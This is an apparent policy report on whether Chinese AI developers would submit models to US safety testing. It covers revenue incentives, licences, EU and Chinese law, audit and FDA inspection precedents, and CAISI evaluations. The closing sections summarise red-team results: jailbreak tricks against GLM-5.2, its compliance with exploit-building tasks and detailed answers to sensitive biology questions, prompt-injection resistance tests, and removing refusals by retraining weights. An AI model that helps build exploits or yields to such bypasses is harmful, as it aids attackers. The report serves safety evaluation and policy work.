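Moonshot's revenue is growing so fast that any estimate of R goes out of date within months. Its annual recurring revenue (current recurring income projected over a year) rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the figure passed $1 billion in August, after K3 came out, and that the company is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

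In June, Moonshot earned over 70% of its revenue from paid access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send queries to the model, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. Overseas API revenue had already quadrupled between September and November 2025, according to an internal letter described in The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026).

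None of these reports gives the share of revenue that comes from Americans. As a rough guide, suppose that Americans account for a fifth of the $1 billion and that Moonshot earns the 24.6% gross margin Zhipu earns on its cloud business. R would be about $49 million a year. If Moonshot had an even chance of passing and would keep a fifth of that profit without approval, its expected gain from applying would be about $20 million. That would cover a modest testing bill, but perhaps not the losses from a worldwide delay.

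Zhipu probably has less at stake. Its revenue was about $142 million in the first half of 2026, and 86.5% of that came from its paid platform and API. Gross profit on the platform and API was about $30 million, so R would be only about $60 million a year at that rate, even if every customer were American. Zhipu does not break down its revenue by country, but China was still its main market and its foreign expansion was concentrated in Southeast Asia, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

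Zhipu's foreign sales could grow quickly, though. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it listed the model anonymously as "Ox-Alpha" on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services through which programmers use models from many developers. Zhipu says it was the most used model on both within a week.

These companies might also lose more than their current profit suggests. Zhipu made a large net loss in the first half of the year, but a single share sale in July raised about $4 billion, more than 28 times its revenue for those six months. Moonshot has been raising money at a valuation of $50 billion ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing. Investors pay such prices because they expect growth, so losing the American market could reduce a company's market value by far more than a year's American profit.

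DeepSeek does not publish regular accounts. In March 2025 it reported that one day of its online service would have brought in about $562,000 if it had charged its highest rates for all use. That comes to roughly $205 million a year worldwide, but DeepSeek said its actual income was much lower, partly because its website and app were free. It released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. On those figures, DeepSeek in early 2025 looked much like the developer in the table that gives its weights away.

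Alibaba has more to lose, because its shares trade in New York and it runs a large international e-commerce business. The U.S. government could therefore hurt it in ways unrelated to AI. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* also notes that Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. Customers can use such a model only through a service Alibaba controls, so without approval Alibaba would lose most of the model's American sales.

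### How a hosting licence raises the stake

Moonshot has a way to charge for K3 even though it gives away the model's weights. Under the licence for its earlier K2 model, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name. The K3 licence, published with the weights on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps a similar condition and also requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. The $20 million threshold for that agreement counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3, so it covers almost every established cloud provider.

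The requirement exempts companies that use K3 internally and products that build the model into a specific feature without giving customers meaningful control over it. But K3's size limits how many customers can avoid paying. Analysts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue* said few customers are likely to run the model themselves because of the computing cost.

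In August, Moonshot was negotiating for up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not agreed on the revenue split, access to data or how to audit usage. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud platforms, and Alibaba was seeking such deals for its own new open-source model.

These deals could strongly affect a developer's decision to submit its model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens (units of text). A 30% share of that price would give Moonshot $4.50 per million tokens, nearly all of it profit, since the host pays for the computing.

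Suppose the table's open-weight developer adopts such a licence, and American cloud firms sell $300 million of access to its model each year. The developer's 30% share adds $90 million to R, bringing the total to $95 million. Without approval, the cloud firms would have to stop selling access, and the developer would keep only $4 million, as before. The expected gain from applying rises from $0.7 million to about $64 million, slightly more than for the developer that sells access directly.

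Such a licence makes MacCarthy's second premise much more plausible for the largest models. But Moonshot could drop these terms for its next model. If American testing became too burdensome, Moonshot could return to a licence like K2's, which would still bring it publicity but not the hosting revenue.

The offer of market access also has to be credible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If Moonshot expects to be shut out whatever the test results, it gains nothing by passing. For a Chinese developer, q is therefore the chance of both passing the tests and then being allowed to sell.

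### Other ways to respond

The simplest way for a developer to avoid submitting its current model is to withdraw from the American market, closing any U.S. office and ending contracts with American customers. This costs little if most of its customers are elsewhere, as Zhipu's seem to be. A developer could also keep a global service running but block American users based on their location and payment details.

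A company that wants American attention would find it more attractive to publish its weights and sell nothing in the United States. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company published the weights of later versions, according to Interconnected. Publishing the weights also helped Moonshot reach users when it lacked the computing power to serve them all itself, and it had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. A testing rule would remove these advantages only if it also kept Americans from getting the weights.

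The last alternative is to submit a weaker version. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (孙, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot launched a Kimi model with better coding and financial research skills but deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Zhipu restricts its models' most sensitive cyber capabilities to vetted security researchers and institutions, and says outside specialists assess high-risk abilities before it publishes weights.

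Companies that already do this would find American tests cheaper to prepare for and easier to pass. A weaker American version would also make the official service safer for the people who use it. But if the developer published the stronger version's weights for the rest of the world, Americans could download them too.

### Could American rules become the global standard?

Supporters of a market-access rule might hope that developers would build every model to American standards, because making one version for everyone is easier. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the European Union often adopt its rules worldwide, even though other countries don't require it. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for this, and AI models meet some better than others.

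- **Market size.** The market has to be so valuable that companies would rather comply than leave. The United States may be that valuable to Moonshot, especially if the cloud deals go through. It probably matters less to Zhipu, which has a large home market.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs expertise and the power to punish. CAISI has shown that it can test a Chinese model, but U.S. penalties would fall mainly on companies with assets or business partners in the country.
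- **Strict standards.** A government has to be willing to demand more than others do. Washington currently has a voluntary scheme, so this condition would be met only if Congress passed something like MacCarthy's rule.
- **Inelastic targets.** Companies must be unable to escape the rule by moving. Bradford argues that rules protecting consumers work well because a company cannot take its customers to another country. This holds for a developer that sells access to Americans. It fails for published weights, which Americans can use even if the developer does no business in the United States.
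- **Non-divisibility.** Making different versions for different markets has to be impractical or too expensive. An online service is easy to divide, since a developer can apply stricter safeguards to American accounts and leave the rest alone. Published weights are harder to divide, because a file released anywhere soon becomes available everywhere.

A developer that wanted American approval for an open-weight model would have to publish the approved version worldwide, because Americans could download a different version released abroad. Safety improvements would then spread to every country. But a developer that did not care about approval would spread its untested version just as widely, including in the United States.

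### What has happened under the EU's AI Act

The European Union already applies rules to foreign developers of advanced AI. Its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*).

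Models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But developers run the tests themselves and do not need approval before release, so complying should cost less than under MacCarthy's rule.

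A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering its model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. A U.S. statute could copy this duty, which would give American officials a contact in the United States. A company that only publishes weights would have little reason to appoint a representative unless it expected to earn money in the United States.

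The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties and from the need to appoint a representative, but only if they do not pose systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow the exemption by excluding models whose licences require some users to obtain separate commercial terms. K3's hosting clause would therefore probably disqualify it, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

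The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access, and fine the developer 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, which would include Zhipu at its first-half rate of revenue. That fine would exceed Zhipu's gross profit from European customers unless they made up a large part of its business.

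Chinese developers showed little interest before those powers took effect. In August 2025, the Commission published its first list of companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A developer can comply without signing, so the list is weak evidence about what Chinese companies will do now that the Commission can fine them.

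Their responses to other European rules are better evidence. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its handling of personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The Chinese technology company Tencent has released Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the European Union. People in Europe can still find the files online, so the exclusion reduces Tencent's legal exposure more than it reduces use of the models.

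American companies have held models back as well. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its 2025 terms for Llama 4 denied people and companies based there the right to use the model. Smith and colleagues had predicted that large multinationals were unlikely to avoid the European market permanently. The prediction has mostly held for companies selling access, which signed the code and kept selling. The clearest refusals came from companies giving weights away, consistent with the decision rule.

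### Computing power as leverage

Washington also controls access to advanced chips, which Chinese developers may want more than they want American customers. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and American companies design the best ones. In *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*, Cheng describes computing power as Moonshot's next constraint.

For years, Chinese companies could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. The November 2026 licensing rule now restricts this. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot's recurring revenue more than tripled in the two months around K3's release, so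 such a delay could cost it more than it earns from all its American sales.

If Washington offered chip licences to developers whose models passed its safety tests, the condition for submitting would become q[(1 − s)R + V] > c, where V is the value of access to the chips. For the developer in the table that gives its weights away, applying would be worthwhile if V exceeded only about $13 million a year. That is small compared with what Moonshot stands to lose from a long delay, so a developer with no interest in American customers could still decide to submit its model in order to get chips.

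The November rule does not make this offer. It applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, and a good test result does not exempt them. Exempting companies that test well would give Chinese developers more computing power, which the rule was written to prevent. A passing result for one model would also be weak evidence about what the company trained next with the chips.

The leverage will shrink as Chinese chips improve. Zhipu says it already runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 domestic chips, and that for coding work they cost about the same as mainstream imported chips. It still reports trouble with the domestic chips' memory. Running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one, so for now Chinese developers have more reason to bargain over chips for training than over chips for serving customers.

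## Whether the developer's government would allow inspection

A foreign developer that wants American customers may need its own government's permission to cooperate fully with American testers. Testers can evaluate a Chinese company's released model without Beijing's help, but an inspection requires access to records and engineers in China, where officials can forbid the company from sharing its files or letting foreigners question its staff.

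A market-access rule that required only evaluations of finished models would mostly avoid this problem. But the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier gives verifiers unredacted records and access to personnel, and a Chinese company could not promise either without its government's approval.

### Chinese laws on disclosure

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law does not name the approving authority. Penalties are heavier for "core data", which covers data related to national security, the economy, public welfare and major public interests, and can include an additional fine of up to 10 million yuan, the loss of a business licence and, in severe cases, prosecution.

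CAISI may not count as a law enforcement body, since it belongs to a standards agency and cannot punish anyone. But under a market-access rule, its findings would affect whether a company could sell in the United States, and its parent department also enforces export controls. A cautious company in Beijing would ask the Chinese government for permission first. MacCarthy suggests that the U.S. government might have a private body do the testing. That could avoid Article 36, but not China's other restrictions.

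China's secrecy law is vaguer. Article 2 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know. Most of a commercial start-up's training logs would probably not qualify, though records of work for the military might. The 2024 revision took effect on May 1 of that year, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). Article 64 of the revised law also protects "work secrets", a category that Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes as not clearly defined. A company that cannot tell which files officials consider sensitive has good reason to disclose as little as possible.

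The export rules deal with AI most specifically. China keeps one list of technologies that companies may not export and a much longer list of technologies whose export it restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates both. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some involving large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15, but exporters had to begin registering certain transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

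In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson explained that, under the proposal, what counts as an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website or app does not count as an export, but installing the model on machines abroad does. On that reasoning, American testers could query a closed Chinese model as ordinary customers do, but a developer that sent them the weights would probably be exporting technology and might need a licence.

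The ministry would make it much easier to publish weights. Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the spokesperson said would come through almost as soon as a company filed. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A Chinese developer could therefore find it simpler to publish a model than to give it privately to a U.S. agency a month before release.

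The draft also covers much the same abilities that American safety tests look for. It would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. If a Chinese model showed these abilities in a U.S. test, the result could become evidence in China that its developer had exported something it should not have. The rules would also ban exports of large models trained on core data, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), so answering even a routine question about training data could be risky.

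### The order not to help with the JD.com investigation

In April 2026 China gave itself a more general way to block foreign investigations. Article 6 of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lets the government's legal department, in practice the Ministry of Justice, declare that a foreign measure reaches improperly into China. Officials consider whether the measure violates international law or harms Chinese interests, and whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct. After the declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help with it. A Chinese company that believes it has to comply can apply for an exception, and officials may allow it to comply within set limits.

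White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that the regulations operate alongside older laws against foreign sanctions and trade restrictions. Beijing has been quick to use the regulations. In May the ministry objected to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it objected to another EU investigation, this one of JD.com, an e-commerce company that had bid $2.5 billion for the German electronics retailer Ceconomy. The European Commission was examining whether Chinese subsidies had given JD.com an unfair advantage, according to China Economic Review's *China orders entities not to assist EU’s JD.com probe* (2026).

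JD.com was in much the same position as an AI developer seeking American approval: it wanted to do business in a foreign market, and the regulator there wanted information first. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports that a Chinese ministry barred all organisations and individuals from assisting the EU's probe, and that a spokesperson accused the EU of demanding "broad and unnecessary information located in China". The Chinese government was evidently willing to put a large private company's foreign deal at risk to prevent access to files.

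However, the declaration concerned the Commission's cross-border investigative practices towards Chinese entities, not the EU's whole subsidy law, according to a summary in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. Beijing might accept a more limited request for AI records, especially one it had negotiated in advance. Most of the Chinese restrictions allow for official approval, so Beijing could permit an inspection, but whether it would is uncertain.

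### Beijing's limits on overseas access

Recent reports suggest that Chinese officials would be cautious about allowing inspection. In the month or so before July 8, 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two people familiar with the talks said they covered both closed and more open models, though any limits might apply only to future releases. One said officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as national security offences, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A company would be unlikely to welcome American inspectors while its government was considering such an offence.

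A second report, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, described limits on sending key training data abroad and on letting foreigners download weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models.

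Some of this concern resembles Washington's. Mark Witzke, a researcher on U.S.-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide its leading models were "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". If Beijing held back the most dangerous models, Americans would get some of the protection MacCarthy wants, even without U.S. inspection. But American officials could not check which models China was holding back or why.

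The October proposal was milder than the July reports had suggested. It favoured open-source releases and did not restrict service access. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release and license models abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese lab leaders also reported no government pressure to close their models, but it suggests that the consensus for open weights might be less durable than the labs believed. Beijing seems willing to let companies earn money and influence abroad as long as it controls transfers of sensitive technology, and inspection would require such a transfer.

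### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audits

The United States has overcome this sort of refusal before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. China would not let the board examine audits done there, citing national sovereignty and state secrets, so the auditors faced conflicting demands from the two governments. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the U.S. stock market regulator, brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks for refusing to hand over audit papers. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the board still had no right to carry out full inspections.

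Congress then set a deadline through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. This penalised the listed company even when its government was responsible for the refusal. In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not fully inspect or investigate accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. During 2022 the SEC published the names of well over 100 companies at risk, adding Alibaba in July. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

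The threat put a lot of money at stake. In September 2022, the 262 Chinese companies listed on the main U.S. exchanges were worth about $775 billion in total, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing had begun to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead any on-site inspection. On August 26, the two sides signed an agreement that allowed the board to choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview the auditors' staff.

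More than 30 board staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. Working in Hong Kong spared Beijing from having a large American team on the mainland, and the inspectors still found serious faults. In May 2023 the board reported that all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits had deficiencies so significant that the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. Across all the firms the board inspected in 2022, about 40% of audits had such deficiencies. Eight audits are a small sample, and inspectors often choose difficult ones, but the results show that the inspectors had real access.

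The board withdrew its finding against China in December 2022, which restarted the countdown to delisting. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period from three years to two, so a new refusal would threaten Chinese listings sooner than the first one did. Even after inspectors gained access, two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC in May 2025 to delist 25 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, over alleged military links. An AI developer considering inspection would notice that meeting one American requirement had not ended the demands to exclude Chinese companies.

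Two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. These were some of the most sensitive companies, and their departure made it easier for Beijing to accept inspection of the rest. A similar bargain on AI could open the records of consumer-focused developers while those doing military work stayed out of the American market.

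### How the FDA inspects foreign drug factories

For medicines, refusing an inspection can have consequences at the border within weeks. Since 2012, federal law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can refuse entry to a drug that appears adulterated without showing that it is harmful. It can also put the factory on an import alert, which lets officials detain later shipments without testing them.

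The power to inspect abroad also depends on foreign governments. In early 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with Chinese ingredients, was linked to dozens of American deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant involved because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. It opened offices in China later that year, but when it tried to send more inspectors from 2012, the Chinese government delayed their visas. The delays eased only after Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013.

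In May 2025 the FDA said it conducts about 3,000 foreign inspections and 12,000 domestic ones a year, across all the products it regulates. The pandemic left a large backlog. In September 2024 the Associated Press counted more than 340 drug factories in India and China that the agency had not inspected since before the pandemic.

Advance notice has made many foreign inspections less revealing. Most American factories get no warning, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that foreign factories often had up to 12 weeks to prepare. Even so, the FDA reported serious problems more than twice as often abroad as at home. In May 2025 it said it would expand unannounced foreign inspections, which it had tried in India and China. But inspectors who need a visa or local help cannot always surprise a factory. Given warning, an AI developer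 could change its records much faster than a manufacturer could rebuild a production line.

American dependence on a product can also weaken the threat of losing market access. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had let factories under import bans keep sending more than 150 drugs or ingredients to the United States, largely to prevent shortages. Many American companies rely on cheap Chinese models and would press for similar exceptions if a popular model were barred from the U.S. market.

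### Whether the same threat would work for AI

Four conditions helped the United States in these cases. It could keep the product out, foreign companies depended heavily on the American market, their governments also had something to lose, and the inspectors had a defined task. AI models meet these conditions unevenly.

The government could end most commercial use of a closed foreign model, much as an exchange can stop trading a share or customs officers can stop a shipment of pills. But it could not recall copies of an open-weight model that Americans had already downloaded. Beijing could therefore refuse inspection of an open-weight developer, knowing that the model would remain in use.

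A government may be more willing to allow inspection when its companies depend on the American market. A Chinese company that lost its New York listing would lose access to a very large pool of investors, although it could list in Hong Kong instead. Indian drug makers earn about a third of their export revenue in the United States. A closed-model developer with many American subscribers could have a comparable stake, but an open-weight developer would need to earn large hosting fees there to have as much to lose.

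In 2022 China's economy was weak, and Beijing had reason to protect private companies' access to foreign capital. It would now lose export income if the United States shut out China's closed models, and the October draft treats service access generously, which suggests that officials value this income. But inspection could expose technology they consider vital to national security, whereas audit papers mostly concern a company's finances. China has even less reason to allow inspection of open-weight models, because it gains influence when developers around the world build on them, and most of that influence would survive an American ban.

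Audit and drug inspectors have a defined task. Audit inspectors read working papers that accountants must keep anyway, and drug inspectors check a factory against written manufacturing standards. Nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent set of records for AI, so a request for training records could extend to research code, data sources and chip purchases. This applies to both open-weight and closed models, but American testers can study published weights without the developer's help, so they could ask the developer for less.

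Beijing is therefore most likely to consent to inspection of a closed model from a company with large American sales, if the inspectors ask only a short list of questions. Under terms like those in the audit agreement, inspectors could work in Hong Kong, choose their own samples and see complete documents. They would also agree not to use the visit to investigate distillation or chip smuggling. American officials might find that promise hard to make, given their accusations against Moonshot.

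For an open-weight model, the threat would probably not be enough by itself. The United States would have to offer China something else, such as easier access to chips or a similar inspection of American companies.

### China's registration of AI services

MacCarthy argues in Just Security that the Chinese government could hardly object in principle to the United States screening AI models, because it already screens them itself.

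Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt. The Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that shows what the assessment examined. The document listed 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other groups covered discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services. Companies had to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96%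 acceptable. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers also had to pass. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer.

A national standard replaced this document in November 2025. The 2024 tests set no pass mark for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so American officials would learn little from a Chinese registration about the dangers MacCarthy wants to test for. The process does show that Chinese developers can handle screening before launch and accept some scrutiny of their training data in order to do business.

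China's own rules also weaken any claim that conditions on market access are unfair in themselves. If the United States tested finished models and held American companies to the same standard, Beijing would have trouble distinguishing that from its own practice. The argument applies less easily to inspection, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and so Chinese rules have not forced either company to open its training records to Beijing.

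A government also has ordinary reasons to share information with its own regulator that it would keep from a rival's. China can punish its own officials for leaks and decide what they do with their findings. It would have no such control over American inspectors. The U.S. government could use a Chinese developer's records to justify sanctions, or pass them to intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which already has a role in the June order's testing scheme.

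The U.S. government would probably react the same way to a Chinese request. The administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, so it seems unlikely to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's training records in return for permission to sell the company's models in Shanghai.

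## What testers can learn without the developer's help

Even if the Chinese government kept American inspectors away from a developer's records, testers could still study whatever the developer had released. They can do a great deal of testing on an open-weight model because they can download the weights and run them on their own machines without contacting the company. CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way, and its results are good evidence of what a market-access rule could achieve without foreign cooperation.

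### Five levels of access

Testers can answer more questions as they get closer to a model and to the people who made it.

| Access | Question it can answer | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do today? | Nobody, beyond opening an account |
| A special service with the outer safeguards off | How capable is the model when nothing filters its answers? | The developer |
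| The weights | What could anyone do with a copy, including after altering it? | Nobody, once the weights are public |
| Training data and records | Where did the model's abilities come from, and did anyone train hidden behaviour into it? | The developer and, in China, probably the government |
| Unreleased models and internal use | What is the developer likely to release next, and what do its own systems already do? | The developer and, in China, probably the government |

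A tester with a customer account sees the model together with any filters the developer runs around it. If the model fails to produce an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester may not know whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. Special access to the model without its filters removes that doubt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public cannot use these models in that form. To test how well an American model's safeguards worked, the testers switched them back on.

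Testers can do more with published weights than through either kind of service. They can choose the hardware and settings, repeat a test as often as their budget allows, and retrain the model to remove its refusals, as a criminal might. CAISI has not reported this kind of retraining in its published work. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested every model with its trained-in refusals intact and described the safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting.

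Weights also stay the same after the test, whereas a developer can change an online service without changing its name. A regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and check whether an American cloud provider was hosting exactly that file. The fingerprint would not match a derivative model, even one that behaved almost identically.

Testers need the developer's records to learn about a model's training data, because the weights contain no readable account of how the developer made the model. Even with both the weights and the records of one model, testers would learn little about the next model, which may already be running inside the company.

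### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out

Open-weight models are the easiest foreign models to evaluate and the hardest to withdraw. Closed models are easier to withdraw but harder to evaluate, because testers see only what a customer sees unless the developer helps.

Testers had access to Kimi K3 first through Moonshot's service and then, within two weeks, through its published weights. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23, a week after the service opened and four days before Moonshot published the weights.

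Between July 23 and July 27, Moonshot could still have held the weights back in response to the findings, but the testers had less evidence than they would have had a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selective set of tests. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could test K3 thoroughly, but nobody could recall the weights.

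MacCarthy objected in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. CAISI can still evaluate these models after publication, so it mainly loses time to test them before release. A developer can also create that time by delaying release, as Zhipu did in August when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

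### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI reported on DeepSeek's models, including V3.1, and in November it gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking many of the same tests. K2 Thinking and V3.1 each solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 16.7% for DeepSeek's older R1 and 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap with GPT-5 was smaller in software engineering, where K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of a set of real programming problems and GPT-5 solved 63%. CAISI considered K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1.

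By the following spring CAISI was expressing the gap in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these values to the results and converts ability into a score on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

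DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. They differed from CAISI's estimate largely because of the choice of tests. On three public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers naturally report tests on which their models do well, and a model may also have seen public questions during training. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from choosing tests by their results, and unpublished tests reduce the risk that a model has seen the questions. But CAISI would need to see the training data to establish how much V4 Pro had learned from public test questions.

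GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier, especially in hacking. Zhipu published it on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and finished its assessment on July 8. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an American model that was six months old, but in cyber ability it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. A single figure for the overall gap would have hidden this difference, and cyber ability matters much more to a safety regulator than mathematics does.

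Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for bypassing refusals. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It resisted every publicly available attack intended to make it follow an outsider's hidden instructions. It withstood custom-made attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models.

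GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI measured only compliance and detail, so the answers could have been wrong. The test shows that the model's safeguards are weak, but not that it could help someone make a weapon. CAISI (2026) added in its shorter summary that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards perform in tests.

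### What the Kimi K3 assessment measured

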